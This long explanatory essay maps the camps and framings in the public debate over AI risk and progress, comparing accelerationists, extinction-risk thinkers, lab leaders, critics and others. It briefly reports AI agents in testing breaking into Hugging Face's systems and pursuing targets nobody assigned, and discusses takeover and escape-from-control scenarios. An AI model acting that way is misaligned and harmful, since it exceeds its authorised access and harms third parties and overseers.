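# Shared assumptions and framing in the public debate over AI risk and technological progress

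## The AI debate, its camps and its vocabulary

The public debate over artificial intelligence is about what the technology will do to people, how soon, and who should set its pace. It began in small online and academic circles and reached the wider public after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. By 2026, company founders, computer scientists, investors, trade unions, religious leaders, senators and YouTube stars were taking part. Some expect AI to cure diseases and end poverty, and some expect it to kill everyone. Others think both predictions distract from harm that AI already does, and still others expect its effects to be closer to those of electricity.

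The terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence come up constantly in the debate. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, or than humanity together. Press reports tend to use the second, stronger sense of superintelligence. For example, Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI*, described it as a hypothetical technology that could exceed the intelligence of all of humanity.

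Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want. Developers train modern systems on data instead of writing their rules by hand, and some researchers told Kaste (2025), a reporter for the American broadcaster NPR, that this has made alignment harder to work out. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, so a future in which people survive but never again control their own affairs would also count.

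### What a frame is

Two people can accept the same facts about AI and describe them so differently that their listeners reach opposite conclusions. Communication scholars call this framing. The usual definition, from Entman (1993) in *Framing*, is selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable) in a way that promotes a particular reading. A full frame includes a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy, though many frames include only some of these. Entman's example is the cold war frame in American news, in which civil wars abroad were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, atheistic aggression was the moral judgement, and American support for the other side was the remedy.

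Newspapers can frame the same AI story differently with little change to the facts. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. One newspaper could report that more than a thousand of the people who build AI had warned that it may outrun human control, and had asked governments for help. Another could report that more than a thousand employees of companies racing to automate AI research had asked the government for ways to slow it, in a statement that commits none of those companies to slowing down.

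Both reports would be accurate. The first presents loss of control as the problem, the speed of progress as its cause, the signatories as conscientious experts and international coordination as the remedy. A reader of the second is more likely to see the companies' own conduct as the problem, suspect hypocrisy and want the companies restrained.

A frame can matter as much for what it leaves out as for what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Entman writes, American elites argued over whether to attack Iraq soon or to try sanctions first and probably attack later. Hardly anyone proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and journalists did not treat the idea as news. People can argue loudly while all accepting the limits of the same frame. Some critics say this is true of the AI debate, where they think the most visible opposing sides share a belief that technology should lead to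 utopia. Entman cautions, though, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it changed any reader's mind.

### Five camps

Accelerationists want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, because they expect large benefits and see delay as harmful. The best-known accelerationists in late 2026 are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the former White House AI czar David Sacks, and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator. Andreessen's firm has put billions of dollars into AI companies, as Fortune (2024) reported.

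The extinction-risk camp believes that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, has argued this for two decades and wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award, lend the camp scientific authority. Dario Amodei shares much of the worry while running Anthropic, a leading AI company.

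Present-harms critics prioritize the harms AI already causes, such as bias, exploitation of workers and concentrated power. Leading figures include Joy Buolamwini, Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru, who researched bias at Google until 2020. A recent example of the camp's writing is Richard Seymour's Jacobin article *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), which treats the industry's warnings of extinction as a bid for investment.

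The normal-technology camp expects AI to spread, and governments to manage it, much as happened with electricity and the internet. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University set out the position in an April 2025 essay. Justen writes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that nobody holds conferences or lobbies for the idea, so "camp" overstates how organised its supporters are. Justen works for a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI-safety work, and discloses this at the outset.

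Populist and religious opponents reject superintelligence for the sake of workers, human dignity, faith or democratic control. Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley speak for them on the American right. *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, in The American Conservative, describes worries there about displaced workers, children, local communities and the power of a small elite. The camp extends well beyond the right. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Institute for Family Studies were among the organisations that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* in March 2026.

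### How the camps formed

Some of these people started out on the same side. In the 1990s Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, all belonged to a mailing list of technological optimists, the Extropians. Around 1998 Yudkowsky wanted to reach the "Singularity", a transformation driven by smarter-than-human intelligence, as fast as possible. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) instead set out at length the fear that such intelligence could be disastrous. OpenAI's founders started their company the next year, partly because they did not trust Google with the technology. Over the same period, researchers who had found racial bias in facial recognition and sentencing software were building the field that the present-harms critics come from. In March 2023, after ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published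 an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for six months. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted that Elon Musk signed it but the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not. That May, however, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Justen recounts that the publicity provoked a backlash from present-harms critics, who asked why speculative dangers were getting all the attention, and from a new accelerationist movement, which called those dangers doomsday fantasies. In October 2025 a much wider group, including Bannon and Prince Harry, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and strong public support for building it.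 Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) reported that by 12 September 2026 Amodei was calling on AI firms to slow down.

### Where the picture of two sides fails

News stories often reduce the AI debate to two opposing camps. When OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in November 2023, the British magazine Prospect explained the crisis as a clash between doomers, who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and accelerationists, who think it will save lives. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) divides the researchers of 2023 differently, into an "AI-Ethics community" occupied with immediate impacts and an "AI-Safety community" occupied with existential threats. Both accounts include a camp worried about existential threats, but only Prospect's includes the accelerationists, and only the paper's includes the AI-Ethics community.

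Dividing the AI debate into three camps helps, but sources differ on which three. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares believers in existential risk, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, using one founding text for each. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center held a public event on nearly the same three camps and remarked that they too often talk past one another. The news agency AFP also found three groups in its guide of 15 September 2026, which eNCA ran as *Doomers and boosters* (2026). AFP's third group, however, is a "cautious middle" of large companies (OpenAI under Altman, Google, Microsoft and Amazon) that talk about danger or safety and keep building AI. AFP's list omits Gebru and her colleagues, the unions, the churches and the Princeton sceptics. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) attributes to Gilardi and colleagues a scheme that divides news coverage into four narratives,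 including one of "balanced risks".

None of these counts is simply wrong, because the number of camps depends on what the counter asks. Asking about speed gives roughly two sides with a hesitant middle. Asking which harms come first also reveals the critics focused on present harms, and it makes the companies' position look more like a way of staying out of trouble than a belief.

The groups also contain people who want incompatible things. AFP lists Amodei and Yudkowsky together as doomers, although Amodei's company is preparing to go public and Yudkowsky wants such companies to stop. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that people who worry about safety have split into those who would race to superintelligence "safely" and those who would not race at all. AFP puts Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with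 Hinton and Bengio, with the accelerationists because he dismisses the existential danger as overblown, but that is a judgement about risk, and people who share it could hold different views about speed.

Alliances also cut across the camps. In July 2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a measure punishing states for regulating AI. Bannon, Hawley and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene opposed it alongside the left-wing senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and it lost in the Senate 99 to 1. The backers of the Pro-Human declaration include safety campaigners such as Pause AI and ControlAI as well as the unions and Christian groups. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, an online pledge for a global slowdown, lists scams, deepfakes and threats to artists' livelihoods alongside the end of humanity. More than one camp also uses the comparison with electricity.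 Laura Weidinger, a Google researcher who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, used it to argue for introducing AI deliberately.

A list of five camps is therefore also a simplification. It has no separate category for the big companies, whose leaders borrow from several camps, or for people whose main goal is to beat China. Justen leaves that last group off his own list because nearly everyone in Washington says they want to beat China and uses that goal to justify contradictory policies.

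### The labels

A listener can often tell which camp a speaker belongs to by the words they use for the subject, which are more informative than the names the camps give each other. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) points out that one faction talks of safety, another of ethics or integrity, and others of security or economics.

"Doomer" is the most common label and the vaguest. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes three views that can get someone called a doomer: that extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, that it is highly probable, or that it is inevitable and there is no point in trying to prevent it. Many researchers and several heads of AI companies hold the first view, Yudkowsky holds the second, and hardly anyone holds the third. People in the field often use "p(doom)"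 instead, meaning the probability someone gives to an AI catastrophe. The writer Rob Bensinger has proposed names for ranges of p(doom), from "AGI-wary" at about 2–20% to "AGI-grim" above 80%, but they have not caught on.

Opponents and journalists use "doomer" far more often than its targets do. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," Amodei said in a podcast interview that Fortune (2025) covered. The forum post *some reasons to not say doomer* makes the best case against the word, arguing that it turns an estimate that a person can revise when the evidence changes into an identity that people defend. Its author thought the word meant someone whose p(doom) was above 80%, but heard several other definitions after asking people at a party. The post concedes that groups sometimes adopt a hostile name and make it stop being an insult.

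"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is the accelerationists' insult for anyone who wants AI to develop more slowly. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* suggests it may be a pun on "incel". The word had appeared in Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) by July 2024. One of the dictionary's quotations undercuts the insult by describing decels as people who still favour building new AI but want it done more carefully.

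Supporters of "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement that took shape on Twitter in late 2022, chose that name themselves. Outsiders now use "accelerationist" for almost anyone who wants AI to advance quickly, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. "Booster" is an even looser term, which appears in the headline of AFP's guide but not in the text.

Neutral names are less likely to bias readers before they have seen the arguments. "Extinction-risk camp" and "present-harms critics" describe what each group fears or prioritizes without implying that it is right or wrong. "Accelerationist" can stay because the people who first applied it to themselves meant it as praise.

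## How each camp describes what is at stake

Readers can use Entman's four parts of a frame (a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy) to analyze each camp's own texts. With AI, it also helps to ask who the writer thinks is in danger, how soon, who should decide, and what alternative the writer has in mind. The alternative is the easiest to miss. A writer who compares a slowdown with a world in which AI cures cancer next year will see the delay as a loss, while one who compares rapid development with the present, in which humanity is still alive, will see the haste as a gamble.

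### Accelerationists

Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 opens with the line "We are being lied to." 404 Media, a technology news site, quotes this line and the supposed lies, including that technology takes jobs, increases inequality and ruins the environment. The manifesto frames fear of technology as the problem and blames whoever spreads it. It presents AI as a lifesaving technology that is being withheld. In a passage reprinted by TechRadar, Andreessen lists causes of death that he says AI could fix, from car crashes to pandemics to friendly fire in war, and concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths. He calls letting people die by preventing the AI that would have saved them "a form of murder".

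Most people see a difference between killing someone and failing to speed up an invention that would have saved them. Andreessen can ignore this difference because he assumes that life-saving AI will arrive on schedule unless somebody interferes. On that assumption, the people in danger are patients and accident victims who are dying now.

Delaying AI would lose some lives that it could have saved, but at most about 60 million a year, which is the number of people who now die annually. The loss would be that large only if AI ended all deaths on the day it was ready, which hardly anyone expects. About 8 billion people are alive, so a year's delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by three-quarters of a percentage point would save that many lives on average, even leaving out future generations. The charge that delay is murder therefore depends on delay doing almost nothing to reduce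 that chance. Andreessen believes this because he thinks there is no such danger. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, from June 2023, he called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error.

He also expects far more people to benefit than are alive today. Jones (2023) quotes his belief that the population could easily reach 50 billion and keep growing as people settle other planets. In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summed up the accelerationist view as dangers behind and utopia ahead. If the only path ahead leads to utopia, the only choice left is how fast to move. Buterin also sees dangers behind, but he sees several paths ahead and thinks some of them are bad.

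In later accelerationist writing, the victims are more often companies than patients. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups and linked the startups' success to American supremacy in technology. Garry Tan makes a similar case against safety rules, arguing, in eNCA's summary, that small companies cannot absorb the costs. In August 2025, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because no company's models were pulling far ahead of the rest. The manifesto has stayed in circulation, though. Horowitz and Andreessen (2026) reissued their podcast conversation about it on New Year's Day.

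Accelerationists want entrepreneurs and their customers to decide, through the market. In Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile*, former technology executive Mike Brock objects that the movement treats progress as a fixed path and so leaves citizens nothing to decide. His objection fits the movement's slogans better than its conduct, since Andreessen and his allies spend lavishly on political action committees, which would be pointless if the path were fixed.

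### The extinction-risk camp

Yudkowsky and Soares put most of their frame into the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). "Everyone" includes the builders, so nobody wins, and "anyone" includes a careful company in a democracy. They see the cause as technical, because training gives developers little control over the goals a system ends up with. If such a system became far more capable than humanity, they argue, it would use the planet's matter and energy for its own ends, and people would die as a side effect.

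They give no date, so a reader who wants to know whether to worry about this decade or the next gets little help. They compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube in hot water will melt, which anybody can predict without knowing the path of each molecule. But people have watched ice melt many times and nobody has watched a superintelligence, so their confidence has to come from the argument about training.

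Soares dislikes the word "risk" because it suggests that the outcome could go either way, whereas he regards death as the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods. On this view, talking about AI risk is like talking about "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff. The word also affects which responses seem reasonable. People manage a risk, insure against it or accept it in exchange for a benefit, but none of these makes sense if the outcome is nearly certain.

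The book proposes an international treaty that would halt work towards superintelligence, require monitoring of the most powerful chips, and allow force as a last resort against anyone who builds in secret. Ordinary life would continue without superintelligence, which means giving up, at least for now, any cures it might have brought.

Many in the camp are less certain than this, and some blame competition more than training methods. Joe Benton, who resigned from a safety team at Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that colleagues across the industry feel their companies are trapped in a race. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (Choe, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the dilemma: a company that stops leaves the field to "less conscientious people", and one that continues risks taking part in enormous harm. Benton's account makes it easier to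 forgive individual researchers, though it also obscures what any one of them could do.

### Laboratory leaders

The heads of the leading AI companies describe AI as both humanity's best hope and a possible catastrophe. In early 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he wrote that the take-off had started and predicted huge gains in science and living standards. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available enough that no person, company or country held too much of it.

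Dario Amodei has mostly covered AI's benefits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and its dangers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). In the second essay, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage" that is "both turbulent and inevitable". Teenagers can get through adolescence well or badly but cannot avoid it, so accepting the comparison means ruling out the option of not building powerful AI. Amodei also warns against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that doom is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI's dangers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei was narrowing the range of possible actions and attacking people who speak too plainly.

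Amodei does give reasons for thinking that refusing to build superintelligence is not an option. One is money. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him calling AI "such a glittering prize" that civilization will find it very hard to restrain. Another is that politics is slow. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's sentient tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He also fears that authoritarian states would build the technology if democracies did not. He therefore compares careful building with a world in which somebody worse builds it, which makes Anthropic's work look much safer than it would if compared with a world without superintelligence.

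In November 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He argued that the danger depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can examine the models' internal workings, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Soares also rejects the dice comparison, but because he expects present methods to fail however carefully a company applies them. Asking each man for a probability of disaster would show how far apart they are but not the reason, which is that they disagree about how much developers' skill and care can change the outcome.

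### Present-harms critics

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published a reply. The four had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Their reply listed the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. These harms, they wrote, "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They were blaming people and companies that a court can fine, whereas someone who warns that "AI could kill us all" is blaming a machine that does not yet exist.

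Bender, a linguist, and the sociologist Alex Hanna go further in *The AI Con* (2025). They call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, and argue that managers use it to replace skilled work with a cheap imitation. In their view, this is already harming workers who lose good jobs and patients, pupils and benefit claimants who get a chatbot where they needed a person. They compare this with a properly staffed school or clinic, a much more modest alternative than Andreessen's world without pandemics. They want workers and the public to decide, through unions, regulation and refusal, and they also recommend ridicule.

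Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, says the economy and democracy are also at stake. SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 and is valued at more than $2 trillion, told investors that the industry was on the verge of AGI or superintelligence. Maréchal calls the underlying beliefs cult-like and objects that mainstream discussion treats conclusions drawn from them as settled fact.

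This frame is weakest where it assumes that the technology doesn't work. Amodei notes that AI models now write most of the code at the major AI companies, and an imitation that good threatens programmers for reasons that have little to do with hype. The argument about who profits and who loses still holds. If anything, it gets stronger, since a machine that can do the job gives an employer more power over the person who used to do it.

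### The normal-technology camp

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, uses its title phrase to describe current AI, predict its near future and prescribe how to treat it. It separates steps that the other camps tend to treat as one: researchers invent a method, such as the large language model; companies turn it into products; people and organisations adopt the products; and their use then spreads through the economy. Each step has its own speed limit, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect transformative effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

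*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which restated their thesis later in 2025, holds that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. A model that could redesign air traffic control can neither help passengers nor crash a plane while the authorities still use equipment from the middle of the last century. Individuals, firms and governments therefore have many chances to shape the result after a laboratory finishes its work, and need to "fret" less about how fast laboratories go. If this is right, Andreessen blames the wrong people for lives lost to delay. Slow hospitals and regulators would cause most of those deaths, and faster laboratories would prevent few of them.

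Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy is resilience, meaning institutions that can react to harms nobody foresaw, together with better measurement of what AI is doing. They think people can keep control of AI systems without first solving alignment, by limiting what the systems have access to. They regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, as incoherent. They also argue that drastic measures against it would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because its harms would then be the familiar ones of technology under capitalism, such as inequality. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not count against laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

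Many readers misunderstand the word "normal" in Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis that AI is a normal technology. The term covers electricity, and it allows for large and unpredictable effects on society. Some readers warmed to the thesis after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they might not have understood it, since it does not depend on progress stalling.

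Events in 2026 have challenged Narayanan and Kapoor's position. While OpenAI was testing its agents in July, they broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The harm came during development, before any customer had adopted the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test with a route to the internet is effectively a deployment, and that they already recommend tighter limits on access. That is a decent answer, but it means deployment can begin inside the laboratory, which gives outsiders a reason to care about what happens there. Their 2025 statement that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, also looks much less plausible now. They had said in advance that their argument didn't depend on it, because limits outside the machine would still apply.

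### Populist and religious opponents

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November 2026 article in the libertarian magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The article's title states Reason's main objection: *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not become law, and in November Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

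Sanders supports a ban on superintelligence, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, but his reasons come from his usual subject, the power of billionaires over workers. In October 2025 his staff on a Senate committee estimated, with help from ChatGPT, that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. By this reasoning, a superintelligence that obeyed its owners perfectly would still be a disaster because of who the owners are, even though it would satisfy an alignment researcher.

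Steve Bannon, from the other end of American politics, also talks about work. He told an interviewer in May 2025 that AI would eviscerate the entry-level jobs people depend on in their twenties. The statement he signed that October asked for both scientific agreement on safety and public support. The extinction-risk camp's argument requires only the scientific agreement. For a populist, public support matters in its own right, because people are entitled to refuse a future they do not want even if it is safe.

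The Vatican is concerned with what human beings are. *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note that two of its departments issued in January 2025, describes AI as a product of human intelligence, not a form of it, and warns against idolatry, the worship of something people have made. Pope Leo XIV explained in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution with an encyclical on labour, and the new pope saw AI as a similar challenge to "human dignity, justice and labour". *Antiqua et nova* welcomes uses of AI that serve people, and places moral responsibility on those who design, sell and use the machines. This position is hard to reconcile with a simple ban, although the note too raises the danger to humanity's survival when it discusses autonomous weapons.

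### Amodei's call to slow down, as each camp would frame it

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry must improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and that in the attack on Hugging Face a swarm of agents had pursued targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

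Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to allowing the evaluators. "Pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because alignment research on the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, but he believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

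Other company leaders largely accepted Amodei's framing, in which responsible builders have noticed a danger and are asking for help with it. Altman committed OpenAI to the embedded evaluators and said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as Choe reported. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta had all signed the employees' statement on pacing.

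In the best-known accelerationist reply, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks wrote that if the companies did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to build it. He opposed their request for relief from antitrust law, which he said would let them form a cartel, and an official approval process that would displace product liability, the rule that makes manufacturers pay for harm their products cause. His reply presents the problem as a group of large firms seeking privileges and the remedy as refusing them, and it does not defend speed. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, also wanted faster progress but took the opposite side, arguing for a slower pace with the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI".

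Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought the companies were making a confession. He told the Associated Press that they had realised they were building Skynet, the murderous computer network of the Terminator films, and that "in winning the race to Skynet, nobody wins". Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would support a harsher description, in which the head of a leading company admits that his technology may escape control and proposes to approach that point more slowly. Amodei himself gave this description some support in November, when he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

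Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, comes nearest to a response from the present-harms critics. Karpf, who studies political communication, grants that Amodei is sincere but asks who will pay the evaluators. Karpf argues that if they earn a fifth of what the people at the next desk earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but their power comes from the state, and Karpf thinks evaluators without that backing would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron. The question of who pays is a good one, but Karpf overstates how far Amodei asked the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require other companies to match Anthropic's commitment, and the November one outlined legislation.

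Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis suggests a less alarmed account, in which a chief executive wants to limit how fast laboratories improve their models, although most of the damage depends on where people let those models act. Narayanan and Kapoor would have reason to welcome the evaluators, who would reduce uncertainty about what happens inside the companies, but to doubt the speed limits. A populist would start with who is proposing the plan. In this view, a few unelected executives have discovered that their product is dangerous and propose to decide among themselves how quickly to release it. The American right was divided. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), a conservative editorial, called Amodei probably the most annoying chief executive in the country and told him to "shut up and dribble", an insult first aimed at athletes who talk about politics. Albergotti's *Pacing the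 frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) examined the companies' finances instead of the dispute between the camps.

Aguirre focused on the essay's reasons, Karpf mainly on its first step and Sacks on its second. Their different framing also obscures some agreement. Sacks and Karpf have little in common politically, but both doubt that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is independent, suspect that Anthropic is seeking an advantage, and want companies to be held responsible for the harm their products do. They disagree over whether the government should also send in inspectors. The European Union has already moved some way towards the remedy they both support. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person will not have to prove negligence.

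### The frames compared

Each row gives the most common version of a frame, and plenty of individuals would quarrel with part of their own row.

| Camp | Problem and cause | Moral judgement | Remedy | Who is at risk, and when | Compared with | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationists | Fear and regulation hold back useful technology | Delay kills | Build faster; leave harm to liability law | Patients and startups, now | A world where AI arrived sooner | Entrepreneurs and customers |
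| Extinction-risk camp | Developers cannot control what a superintelligence would aim at | Building it is reckless, whoever does it | A treaty to halt it | Everyone, at an unknown date | Life without superintelligence | Governments acting together |
| Laboratory leaders | Capabilities are outrunning safety work, and competition makes this worse | Refusing to build and rushing are both irresponsible | Careful building, evaluators, limits on speed | Everyone, within a few years | Less careful or authoritarian builders | Companies first, then governments |
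| Present-harms critics | Companies use automation to exploit people and gather power | The harm is an injustice, and hype excuses it | Regulation, unions, refusal | Workers and the people AI is used on, already | Well-staffed services and fair work | Workers, the public and regulators |
| Normal-technology camp | Institutions adapt badly to a powerful general technology | Panic and complacency both do damage | Resilience, and control over how people use AI | Society at large, over decades | Electricity, the internet and other past technologies | Existing institutions and the organisations that use AI |
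| Populist and religious opponents | An unaccountable elite is replacing human work and judgement | It offends against dignity and self-government | A ban or strict limits; human responsibility | Workers, families and believers, now and in the coming decade | A society that keeps people at its centre | Voters, and for the churches, conscience |

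## Does the debate assume that technology should lead to utopia?

Marc Andreessen calls delaying AI a form of murder, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants a treaty to stop AI development. Several writers nevertheless think the two men want much the same future, in which technology has ended disease and scarcity and humanity's descendants live among the stars. If these writers are right, the most prominent dispute about AI is over how to reach a utopia, and anyone who takes a side has accepted that goal before hearing an argument for it.

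### One goal and one disagreement

The clearest version of this claim is in AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, an essay from a group that researches the future of AI. The blogger Scott Alexander had noticed that people who try to make AI safe and people who try to make it more capable seem to belong to one community, whereas environmentalists and oil companies keep well apart. AI Impacts explains this by saying that the two kinds of AI researcher have nearly the same philosophy:

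1. Both believe that humanity's long-term goal should be a technological utopia.
2. Both believe that AGI is the most useful tool for building it.
3. Their main disagreement is over how hard it will be to align AGI with human values.

Outsiders can reject any part of this shared belief, which the essay breaks into four questions on which they differ. With the essay's answers in parentheses, these are: whether humanity should have long-term goals (yes), whether those goals should be utopian (yes, with caution), whether the obstacles are mostly technological or mostly social (a bit of both), and whether AGI is the best way past them (no). The criticism therefore comes from a cautious utopian who doubts that AGI is the right tool.

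The author explains what seems odd by comparing it with energy, where the matching belief would be that society should have abundant energy and that fossil fuels are the best way to get it. Oil companies believe this, but most environmentalists don't. Some reject abundance and want less economic activity, and others want plenty of energy from the sun, the wind or uranium. Only the environmentalists who scrub sulphur from coal smoke or build pipelines that leak less accept that fossil fuels will stay important. AI Impacts thinks safety researchers resemble this last group, which would explain why they so often join or start AI companies. The author would like to see more people who, like wind-power advocates, pursue their goal another way, by working directly on long lives and space travel, and asks how much compute colonizing the stars would take.

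The comparison fits the history of the field. Anthropic's founders, for example, left OpenAI because they thought it cared too little about the dangers, and then built a rival. But it fits Yudkowsky and Soares poorly, because an engineer who makes pipelines safer does not ask governments to shut the wells by treaty. A closer counterpart would be someone who thinks oil is the most valuable substance in the universe and wants everyone to leave it in the ground until a much wiser generation can burn it safely, and it is hard to think of an environmentalist who holds that view.

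### Other versions of the claim

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the longtermist movement and now attacks it, likewise sees little distance between accelerationism and effective altruism, and calls the quarrel between them a "family dispute". Longtermists give great weight to the far future, and many of them are also effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. Torres wrote in Truthdig that on a map of ideologies five feet square, accelerationism and effective altruism would lie about an inch apart, and both would be about three feet from the people who study AI's present harms.

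Torres supports this with good quotations. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, makes a moral case for settling space and argues that if future civilization is good enough, people should hope it is also big. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, wants humanity to spread among the stars and has said that the two movements "align on quite a few things". Verdon wants to maximize the energy that civilization uses, while longtermists want to maximize something like the total value of the lives in it, but Torres thinks the results of pursuing either goal would be nearly identical.

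Torres's map is right to place Yudkowsky and Verdon an inch apart in their ultimate goals, but it leaves out what governments should do next year, which is what most of the public argument is about. On that question the two are at opposite extremes, and Yudkowsky might be close to some of the present-harms critics, who also want the state to restrain AI companies.

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan identifies a different shared belief in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. He writes that both sides believe in a coming "historic threshold" beyond which everything recognizably human may dissolve. He traces the idea to ancient and medieval theology, in which the perfection of mind also meant its end. Some mystics wanted to hurry towards that end, while the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa warned against arriving too quickly. People can expect such a threshold without wanting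 to cross it, though. Moynihan thinks the risks are very real, and he treats the religious echoes as a reason to describe them carefully, not as a refutation.

In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces both camps to a much more recent source, a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within about three decades and thought the result might be delightful or awful. Ray Kurzweil and other optimists took up the delightful possibility, and Yudkowsky took up the awful one.

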